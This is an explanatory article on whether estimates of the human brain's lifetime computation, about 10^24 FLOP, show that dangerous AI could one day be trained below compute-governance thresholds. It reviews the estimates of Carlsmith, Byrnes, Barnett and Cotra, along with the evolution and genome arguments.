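# Human-brain learning efficiency as a bound on the training compute for dangerous AI

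## The argument and the terms it uses

A person grows from a newborn into a competent adult using a limited amount of computation. Nobody knows the exact amount, but a common central estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^24 arithmetic operations between birth and age thirty. A few writers on artificial intelligence argue that a machine with equally good learning methods could learn as much with the same computation, which is a small amount for today's AI industry. They conclude that, some years from now, dangerous AI projects might be too small for governments to catch by tracking very large computing projects.

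### Operations, rates and training runs

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers that have decimal places. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a whole data centre works. A law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens a total of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled; by the same analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. The two are easy to confuse because other documents, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), write the rate as FLOPS, which differs from the total by only one letter.

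Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies have used for training, has a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At that rate, one H100 does roughly 9×10^19 FLOP in a day, and a thousand of them do the same amount in about a minute and a half. Lawmakers can therefore limit either the total computation used to train a model or the size of the cluster (the linked group of chips) used to train it, and the two limits affect different people.

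Current AI models are neural networks. A neural network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Developers start with random weights, then feed the network data, measure the error in its outputs, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating these steps an enormous number of times. This whole process is a training run, and the FLOP it uses are the model's training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final "pre-training" run, in which the model picks up general knowledge from a large and varied body of data. They leave out the trial runs before it and the refinements after it.

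Inference is the use of a finished model. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, although a service with hundreds of millions of users can eventually use more computation for inference than for training. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Peter Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of ability) may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The same model can then run on a few GPUs. Restraining AI by controlling hardware is therefore much easier before a model exists than after.

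### Why governments count training compute

A regulator would like to identify the riskiest models before anyone has trained them, when there is nothing to test. Training compute can be estimated at that stage, because a developer has to plan roughly how many chips a run will use and for how long, or how large the model and its dataset will be. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes how to estimate the FLOP from either pair of figures. A government can therefore demand an audit before the run starts. AI chips are also scarce and hard to hide. They are physical goods from a supply chain that a few firms dominate, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed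 case for regulating compute, estimated that data-centre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. Training compute also roughly tracks ability. As it rises, a model's average error falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law. Practical skills improve less smoothly. During the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, performance on arithmetic was near zero in the smaller models and then jumped at about 2×10^22 FLOP.

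Few defenders of training compute as a measure think it is precise. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but uses it because it has nothing better, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Much of the measure's appeal is that rules based on it affect very few developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny and notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

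All this works as long as dangerous models need very big training runs, which is the premise that the argument from the brain challenges. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a short summary from a British research institute, states that training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of chips, which "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously".

### The argument in seven steps

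1. The brain does some amount of useful computation each second, and neuroscience allows a rough estimate of it in FLOP/s.
2. Over the years from birth to adulthood, the central estimate adds up to about 10^24 FLOP. Call this total the lifetime estimate.
3. Human beings exist. So at least one learning method reaches human-level ability with no more computation than that.
4. AI developers need less computation each year to reach a given ability, and their methods may in time become as efficient as the brain's. A training run that gets to human level within the lifetime estimate is a brain-efficient run.
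5. The hardware for such a run is modest next to the data centres that AI companies now build, and it gets cheaper.
6. Governments that look for enormous runs on enormous clusters would therefore miss it. A trigger of 10^26 FLOP sits a hundred times too high.
7. So control through compute can hold back dangerous AI only for a time.

The following sections test these steps one at a time. An error in some would damage the conclusion more than an error in others. If the brain computes ten times faster than the central estimate, the total in step 2 rises to 10^25 FLOP. That is still below a 10^26 trigger, so the conclusion holds, with a smaller margin. The argument is more vulnerable at step 4, because the existence of people shows at most that a sufficiently good learning method is possible, and such a method could still take a century to find.

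Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's computing power for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares the exercise to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks a new one needs. The count might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but the minimum could be much lower, because one bridge doesn't show how to build bridges efficiently. That possibility supports the argument, since a learning method better than the brain's would need even less than 10^24 FLOP. But the analogy also weakens the argument, because someone with 100,000 bricks may still not know how to build a bridge.

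Step 6 involves an unstated choice, because a government could lower its trigger to 10^24 FLOP or below. Doing so would give up some of the narrow targeting that made compute attractive to regulate. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers only large companies, not university laboratories or start-ups. Peter Barnett describes how governments have to lower the threshold and inspect smaller and smaller clusters as training takes less compute. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, control through compute would probably no longer be feasible. Step 7 is better read as saying that control becomes increasingly burdensome than as saying that it fails on a particular date.

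### Who has made the argument

The fullest version is *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) by Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI. Byrnes asked how much computing power it would take to run an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, about three years after people had learned how to build one. Byrnes gave a 75% probability that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run it at human speed. Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper limit on what the AGI would need, and settles on 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative figure. The graphics card in such a PC, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs about 8×10^13 FLOP/s.

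That estimate concerns inference. Byrnes extended it to training by pointing out that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, apparently extrapolating from language models, had estimated the equivalent ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes offers no good explanation for the gap. But if the ratio for a brain-like AI is closer to 20, people could train one from scratch on what Byrnes calls "abundant and untraceable hardware".

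The difference between FLOP, a count of operations, and FLOP/s, a rate, matters here. Running at 10^14 FLOP/s for twenty years takes about 6×10^22 FLOP, well under the lifetime estimate of 10^24. One RTX 4090 at its full rate would need about 24 years to do that much computation, roughly the length of a human childhood. Finishing in a month would take about 300 cards. That is still a small operation, and Byrnes thinks the true requirement may be far lower.

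In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes restated the case more strongly, arguing that once someone has found and developed the right methods, tens of thousands of actors around the world will probably be able to train a superintelligent system. Knowing where the giant data centres are and what code they run would then help governments only marginally. Byrnes bases this on what he admits is a minority view, that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and AI agents, will never reach superintelligence, and that a different and far more efficient kind of AI has yet to be discovered. The seven steps do not depend on that view, because steady reductions in the compute needed to train ordinary language models would also suffice if they went far enough.

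In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) takes the figure of 10^24 FLOP from Carlsmith's median estimate for the brain. He infers that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about that much compute, at a cost then of around $1 million. For Barnett, this was one reason to think that a lasting ban on advanced AI would require intrusive worldwide surveillance. A reader objected that the inference assumes AI training methods as good as human learning. Barnett replied that the word "eventually" made this a low bar, because algorithms only have to keep improving during the pause until they match the brain. This is a fair answer about an indefinite pause, but it is a much weaker argument against a pause of five or ten years, where the outcome depends on how fast the methods improve.

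Many people accept a version of the conclusion without mentioning the brain. Sastry and colleagues concede that training to a given level of performance becomes "somewhat less governable" every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks this as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute governance, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that such governance could become ineffective if algorithms keep improving at their present pace. But extrapolating a trend doesn't show where the fall in training requirements might end. The brain gives some indication, because if a single lifetime is the right thing to count, which some people dispute, the requirement can fall at least as far as the lifetime estimate.

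### What counts as dangerous

The lifetime estimate is about human-level ability and the conclusion is about danger, so the argument has to connect the two. Peter Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is the widest. It covers a system that can cause catastrophic harm directly, one that can substantially help someone develop a system that does, and one that someone could modify to do either. A model that can automate AI research therefore counts, even if it could not hurt anyone by itself, because it might help produce a successor that could. It might also find rapid improvements in algorithms without another large training run. From here on, "dangerous" has this meaning.

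The two proponents of the brain argument use more demanding standards. Byrnes means AI as capable as von Neumann. Matthew Barnett means AI that can automate nearly all human intellectual labour for under $25 per hour of work as a human would experience it. A system that meets either standard would almost certainly be dangerous in Peter Barnett's sense, since AI research is intellectual labour. Choosing von Neumann rather than an ordinary person makes little difference to the compute estimate, because his brain presumably used about as much computation as anyone else's.

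An AI may well be dangerous below human level, too. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins with superhuman accuracy, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. Sastry and colleagues cite it as a sign that a specialised model with harmful uses could fall outside any rule about compute. A model that speeds up AI research might likewise fall short of a human adult in most other respects. For such models 10^24 FLOP is a generous allowance, and developers don't need to match the brain's efficiency to build them.

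The definition also treats danger as a fixed level of ability. The best reply from defenders of compute governance is that the worst risks come from whichever systems are furthest ahead. The computation needed to reach a particular level falls over time, as Sastry and colleagues accept, but the computation needed to reach the frontier keeps rising for as long as bigger runs produce better systems, so the few developers with the biggest clusters would remain the right ones to regulate. Byrnes had already rejected this argument in 2023. Whether an AI can create a pandemic depends on what it can do, and a more capable AI in someone else's data centre helps only if its owners use it to protect everybody. Byrnes doubts that they will, given how little today's governments have done to stop gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. That seems right for pandemics but is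 less clear for something like cyberattacks, where a defender with the better model can find and repair the weak points first.

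## How the figure of 10^24 FLOP is derived

The lifetime estimate multiplies the number of FLOP/s that would be enough to do what a brain does by the time people take to reach their most productive age, roughly thirty years. The rate is much harder to estimate than the time. Matthew Barnett, Steven Byrnes and Ajeya Cotra all start from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) to estimate it.

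Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts in neuroscience and other fields. He wanted to estimate a processing speed, in FLOP per second, that would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task a person can, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week, given the right software. He did not try to count the operations a brain performs, because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic and there is no obvious way to convert what they do into FLOP. He also assumed that the computer would have enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep its processors busy. He estimated this speed in four ways.

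### Counting the signals between neurons

A neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along a fibre that branches out to thousands of other neurons. Each junction with another neuron is a synapse. When a spike reaches a synapse it usually releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire a spike of its own. Carlsmith reasoned that whatever happens inside a cell affects behaviour only by changing the signals that the cell sends to others. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out most of the biology. He calls this the mechanistic method, and he trusts it more than the other three. At its core is one multiplication:

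synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, which Carlsmith rounds to 100 billion. Most estimates put the average number of synapses per neuron between 1,000 and 10,000, so the brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses in total. Synapses are harder to count than cells because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

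Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but they rarely do. The best evidence about the average comes from the brain's energy supply. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, have enough energy for only about 0.16 spikes per second. Even with assumptions that all understated the energy a spike uses, he got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Direct recordings often suggest higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Many earlier writers assumed 10 or 100, which is one reason their totals were higher.

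The last input is the computation each spike requires. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the simplest model just adds one stored number, the strength of the synapse, to a running total in the receiving neuron. This takes one FLOP, and 8-bit precision would probably be enough. But a real synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP as his high value, to cover Sarpeshkar's figure and leave room for omissions.

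The full sum then runs as follows:

- Low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- Middle: 3×10^14 synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP = about 10^15 FLOP/s
- High: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

The middle line uses the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, and it lands on the 10^15 that everyone quotes.

This estimate covers what happens at synapses, but a model must also calculate when each neuron fires. The compute for that may not be negligible, even though there are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses. A simulation may have to recalculate every neuron's state hundreds or thousands of times a second, whereas the estimate counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. The amount of compute depends on how detailed the model of a neuron needs to be.

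| Model of a single neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, a simple function common in artificial neural networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 | 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations, treating the cell as a single compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |
| Deep neural network by Beniaguev and colleagues | 10^7 | 1 ms | about 10^21 |

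Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how currents flow through a neuron's membrane, are already more detailed than the task requires, so he stops at 10^17. The bottom row is the most worrying exception. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer network that predicted the output of a very detailed simulation of one cortical neuron with millisecond accuracy. If every neuron in the brain needed such a network, the lifetime estimate would be 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^24. But the experiment shows only that a network of that size is big enough to imitate the simulated cell, and a smaller one might also work.

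The estimate also has to include the compute the brain uses for learning, which is arguably the part that matters most for estimating training compute. Synapses strengthen and weaken with experience, and new ones grow. Carlsmith includes these changes because learning a new task is one of the things the brain can do. Simple rules for adjusting a synapse take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, takes roughly twice the compute of running a network that does not learn. The brain's energy use also loosely suggests that learning adds a limited amount of compute, since over half of the cortex's energy goes on ordinary signalling, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. Carlsmith concludes that learning probably takes no more than 100 FLOP per spike, which keeps the total within the same range. He also calls learning one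 of the largest uncertainties in the method, and there is no agreed account of how the brain learns.

The brain also sends signals in other ways, such as through hormone-like molecules that drift between cells, electric fields, and non-neuronal cells called glia. The estimate includes no additional compute for these. Most are slower than spikes or reach whole groups of cells at once, and some may do no computing. A neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release a single packet of a hormone-like molecule.

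The main weakness is that the estimate counts computation per spike and not per time step. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses at 1 FLOP each come to between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s. The ends of the range are also less principled than they look, because Carlsmith started with one FLOP per spike and then checked which more complicated models a hundredfold margin would cover.

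A more basic problem is that nobody knows which details matter. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report, no one had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. The estimate could also be too high, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so modelling each one separately might be wasteful. Carlsmith finds the reasons to expect a lower number more convincing than those to expect a higher one.

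### Scaling up from part of the brain

The functional method starts with part of the nervous system whose job a computer can already do, measures the computation the job takes, and scales up to the whole brain. This avoids the question of which details matter.

The retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye, is the traditional choice. It sends its output to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. The roboticist Hans Moravec treated the retina as a detector of edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, one detection took about 100 calculations, and he allowed ten detections per second for each fibre. That gives 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, weight or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per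 second for the whole brain.

Newer models of the retina give much higher estimates. One neural network that predicts the spikes of salamander retinal cells would need about 10^13 FLOP/s for a full retina, and another, trained on primate cells, would need about 10^14. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The networks' task is harder than that of Moravec's programs because they predict the exact output of each cell, and their size reflects their designers' choices. Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is too low. Any estimate from the retina also assumes that the rest of the brain resembles it, although the retina is more specialised and probably learns less.

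His other example is the visual cortex, which processes vision. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the comparable rate is 10^10 FLOP/s. Scaling this to the whole brain takes two guesses. In the middle case, recognising pictures occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and doing it as well as a person takes 100 times more computation than EfficientNet-B2 uses. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain. Other guesses give 10^13 to 3×10^17. Carlsmith calls his values for these two inputs "very made-up" in his summary of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). The visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, so it isn't clear what share of its work a classifier replaces.

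### Energy and communication as checks

The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least about 3×10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7×10^21 erasures per second. An ideal computer with the same power supply could therefore do 7×10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, or about 10^21 if each erased eight. If it used the multiplication circuits found in present-day chips, it could do about 10^19.

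This would be a firm upper limit if the brain had to erase at least one bit for every FLOP that a computer needs to match it. That isn't guaranteed, because in theory a machine can do arbitrarily complex computations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still thinks the requirement is probably below these limits, partly because several experts were confident that it is.

There are good reasons to think the brain computes far less than Landauer's limit would allow. One is that nerve fibres spend energy carrying spikes, which involves no computing. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes notes that a typical spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the basic unit of thermal energy. If the brain ran anywhere near Landauer's limit, each spike would have to represent millions of FLOP of unavoidable work, which he finds very hard to believe. The limit therefore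 helps rule out absurdly large estimates but does little to settle whether the brain performs 10^14 or 10^17 FLOP per second.

Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly. A well-designed computer can move data about as fast as it can process it, so the speed at which the brain moves information may indicate roughly how much it computes. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain with Nvidia's V100, a chip that performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and judged that the brain's communication capacity was similar or worse, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts reached a much higher estimate. It counted each spike at a synapse as one message, which means the brain passes 2×10^13 to 6×10^14 messages a second. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each message they passed per second, and the same ratio would put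 the brain at 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

The two answers differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith vetted neither. Both depend on the assumption that brains evolved the same balance between computing and communicating that chip designers choose, even though the demands of sending signals over long distances are very different for a brain and a supercomputer.

### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. These are his personal probabilities, and he says experts have reached no consensus. He also suspects that his interviewees leaned towards low estimates, because of who agreed to talk and who recommended whom.

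Several of the ranges overlap at around 10^15 or 10^16, which is somewhat reassuring, but the overlap would be stronger evidence if the methods were more precise. A method with a range of 10^13 to 3×10^17 was always likely to agree with the mechanistic sum. The figure of 10^15 is based mostly on that sum, which uses neuroscientists' estimates from 2020, so better synapse counts or firing-rate measurements would change it directly.

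The probabilities also have a long upper tail. "More likely than not" allows nearly a 50% chance that 10^15 is not enough, and most of that probability could lie well above 10^15. But the true minimum may instead be lower than any of these figures, as Carlsmith's bridge analogy implies.

### Byrnes's case for a lower rate

Byrnes accepts Carlsmith's framework and revises its inputs downwards. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better guess than 10^15. In his reading, the higher count comes from an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and from a calculation that rounds up several figures and counts thousands of synapses for every neuron, though only some types have that many. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1, because the cells that fire fastest are small and have few synapses, so they should contribute little to an average over synapses. He assumes 1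 FLOP per spike and suspects that even this is too high. He cites a model of cortical neurons in which a response occurs when all the synapses in any one cluster receive spikes at once. A chip could compute this with a few logical ANDs and ORs.

Multiplying his preferred values gives 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Byrnes then argues that the true requirement is lower still, because running an algorithm takes much less compute than simulating the tissue that runs it. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can get the same answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes's post gives the real example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to reproduce its behaviour perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, but 25-megahertz PCs in the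 1990s could play the same games with small imperfections.

By analogy, programmers who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for a chip without simulating neurons. Byrnes suggests that this might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100, though he admits that he offers no justification for the number. He also expects small savings from leaving out abilities such as smell. Because of these savings, he regards his upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s as cautious. When he wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was much higher, at 3×10^17 FLOP/s for running a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration.

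Readers of the post raised several objections. One accepted Byrnes's count of spikes but pointed out that they are spread thinly across the brain's connections, while a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers. To run the brain's network in that form, the card would have to process ten times as many connections, most of them zeros, 100 times a second, which takes 10^17 FLOP/s. The same reader thought that memory would be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Another reader, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, argued that a synapse does multiply and add, and that a simulation should update each synapse a thousand times a second. With 68 billion neurons and 1,000 connections each, this comes to about 7×10^16 operations per second.

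The first reader also held that the brain's sparse wiring makes it more efficient than a dense artificial network. Byrnes replied that the brain doesn't seem to get much more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does, and may well get less. He told the engineer that a chip need not copy the brain connection by connection. Chips, unlike neurons, are fast enough for operations that take more than a couple of steps in sequence, so a programmer might write a single unit that does the job of a small column of about 100 neurons without simulating each one. Byrnes may well be right about what is possible, but his answer to the engineer depends on people understanding the algorithm well enough to rewrite it. He acknowledges that the main risk is that researchers might miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

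Byrnes's lower synapse count and firing rate correct measurements of the brain, and they seem reasonable. The factor of 100 deserves less trust because it is a prediction about future engineering. Humans are evidence that a learner can manage with as much computation as the brain uses, but not with a hundredth of it.

### From a rate to a lifetime

A year has about 3.2×10^7 seconds, so thirty years come to 9.5×10^8, which people round up to 10^9. The central estimate is then:

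10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The table gives the result for other rates and compares each with a trigger of 10^26 FLOP.

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Where the rate comes from | Lifetime total (FLOP) | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of the mechanistic sum; Byrnes's preferred inputs | 10^22 | 10,000 times smaller |
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper bound; Christiano's comparison with a V100 | 10^23 | 1,000 times smaller |
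| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central value | 10^24 | 100 times smaller |
| 10^16 | Low end of AI Impacts' estimate | 10^25 | 10 times smaller |
| 10^17 | High end of the mechanistic sum | 10^26 | equal |

Within the range Carlsmith finds plausible, the choice of computation rate can change the total by a factor of 10,000. The other choices matter far less. Counting 20 years of childhood instead of 30 cuts the total by a third. Byrnes thinks even 30 years is far too generous, since the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, but stopping at 15 only halves the total. Leaving out sleep cuts it by roughly another third.

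That spread is wide enough to change the conclusion of the brain argument. In the bottom row of the table, growing up takes 10^26 FLOP, so a training run as efficient as the brain would not fall below a threshold of 10^26. In the top row, it takes 10^22 FLOP, which is about a thirtieth of the 3×10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and far below any threshold now under discussion for frontier models. Carlsmith considers it unlikely but possible that the brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s, in which case a lifetime would take 10^30 FLOP and governments would have no reason to worry about the brain estimate.

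### Cotra's lifetime anchor

The multiplication became well known through Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which she also wrote at Open Philanthropy. This draft report forecasts when people will be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic impact comparable to raising world growth from about 3% to about 30% a year. Cotra compared the likely training compute with six quantities from biology, which she called anchors. Her lifetime anchor is 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP. This was only about ten times the compute used in the largest training run of 2019, which produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II.

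Even assuming that a human lifetime was the right thing to count, Cotra raised her median by a factor of about 1,000, from 10^24 to roughly 10^27 FLOP. Her most concrete reason was that artificial networks need far more experience than people do. At human reading speed, GPT-3's training text would fill about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000. Bigger networks also tend to need more data, so a network ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. She also drew an analogy with other technologies. Human products typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, but 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture, and Cotra thought that training resembled manufacture. She added a little for whatever knowledge evolution gives babies at birth. She describes the choice of 1,000 as somewhat arbitrary, and put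 a very wide range of uncertainty around it.

Cotra then gave no probability to values below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values up to 10^27. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train, and she reasoned that if a run of that size, or one a few hundred times bigger, could produce an AI that transformed the economy, some rich company would probably have done it already. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, much more than any other anchor lost.

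Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5%, largely because of the argument about rich companies and the evidence that machines need many more examples than people to learn a similar skill. She saw only two ways it could be right. Either a model much smaller than the brain would be enough if trained on tasks with feedback within seconds, or researchers would find a way to train a large model on far less data than existing trends implied. She put 65% on three anchors that extrapolate from the neural networks of the time, with medians from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

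Cotra's weights, including the 5%, apply to the algorithms of 2020 plus two to five years of further work, so the 5% is not the probability that the brain argument is correct. She expected later algorithms to need less compute, possibly even less than 10^23 FLOP. The brain argument is about the efficiency that algorithms eventually reach, so it could be correct even if the algorithms of 2020 were unlikely to have reached that efficiency already.

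Byrnes replied to her in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). He asked what would follow if human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that differs fundamentally from deep neural networks and that nobody has worked out yet. He did not fully endorse this assumption, but thought it worth exploring. If it holds, the data requirements of GPT-3 or AlphaStar are irrelevant, and companies can hardly have overlooked a profitable algorithm, because nobody has developed it yet.

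Byrnes also accused Cotra of double counting, because Carlsmith's conversion of neurons into computer operations already includes the inefficiency of doing a brain's work on a chip. He uses electricity as an example. At 5×10^9 FLOP per joule, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s uses 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times what a brain uses. Byrnes argues that it would make no sense to multiply this by another 1,000, to 200 megawatts, because human inventions are generally less efficient than nature's. He thinks the correct adjustment factor is well below 1, for the same reason that multiplying numbers directly on a laptop is faster than simulating a calculator on it.

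The charge of double counting seems fair against the analogy with manufacturing, but it doesn't answer the point about data. GPT-3 needed about 100 lifetimes of text, and Byrnes can discount that only by assuming a different kind of algorithm. For anyone who expects dangerous AI to come from networks like today's, some upward adjustment was right in 2020, when those networks were not yet efficient enough to produce it with 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor implies that they had to become about 1,000 times more efficient, and the medians of the anchors she preferred imply a factor of at least ten million.

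## What the brain's figure bounds and what it does not

If Carlsmith's central value is right and growing up takes about 10^24 FLOP, then the brain reaches human ability with that much computation. The most efficient possible learning method needs no more than the brain does, so the lifetime estimate is an upper limit on the minimum computation required.

The brain's figure limits only the training compute that the best possible method would need. Call that amount C_min, and let C(t) be the amount needed by the best method known in year t. The existence of people shows that C_min is at most 10^24 FLOP. C(t) can't be lower than C_min, but it could be anywhere above it. It could stay at 10^30 FLOP for another century or fall below 10^24 next year.

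So 10^24 FLOP is not the minimum compute needed to train dangerous AI, nor is it a prediction of how much engineers will need. Anyone who expects engineers to match the brain's efficiency needs other evidence, such as the record of past progress.

The sum also leaves out some of what a child learns from. Parents and teachers pass on knowledge from earlier generations, and the physical world provides experience without any computation. A machine can get much of that knowledge from text, but its developers may need robots or a simulation to give it practice at acting in the world. The computation for a simulation would be in addition to the 10^24 FLOP.

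### Evolution as the real training run

A baby's brain is not an untrained network, because natural selection shaped nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years before humans existed. Perhaps evolution did most of the training and childhood adds only the final adjustments. On this view, the total should include the computation of all the brains that natural selection worked on, and 10^24 FLOP is only a small part at the end.

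Cotra made this total one of her six anchors and gave it a weight of 10%. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her sum. The first neurons appeared about a billion years ago, which she takes as 10^16 seconds. Around 10^21 animals were alive at any one time, and the average one did about as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10^4 FLOP/s:

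10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

That is 10^17 times the lifetime estimate. If developers had to repeat all of that computation, dangerous AI would be far out of reach and a trigger of 10^26 FLOP would be much too low.

Ahuja and Schmidt revised the figure by starting from energy. Ege Erdil had earlier converted all the sunlight that reached the Earth over the period into computation at Landauer's limit, which gave 10^45 FLOP. Living things are on average far less efficient than that, so Ahuja and Schmidt used the rate at which a human brain or a whole human body turns energy into computation. The brain's rate gives 6×10^40 FLOP and the body's gives about 2×10^40, which they adopt as their best upper bound. This is a fifth of Cotra's figure, a small difference compared with the gap of 10^17 to be explained.

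Other critics think the total should be higher. Jennifer Lin pointed out that rerunning evolution would also require simulating a complex environment, and bodies to connect the brains to it. Nuño Sempere's rough figure for the environment, 4×10^29 FLOP or more, would be negligible next to 10^41, but simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take about 10^60. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours trying to narrow this down and gave up. They also noticed that the critics were confusing how much computation evolution did with how much people would need to imitate it.

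### What a genome can hold

The usual reply to the evolution objection is that evolution passes on its results mainly through the genome, which is small. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so a genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or just under 800 megabytes. The brain has at least 10^14 synapses, and storing one bit for the strength of each would take about 16,000 times the genome's capacity. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning, estimates in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain has 2×10^14 synapses storing roughly 5 bits each, which raises the ratio to 160,000. Even GPT-3's weights, at 32 bits each, take up 700 gigabytes, or about 900 genomes.

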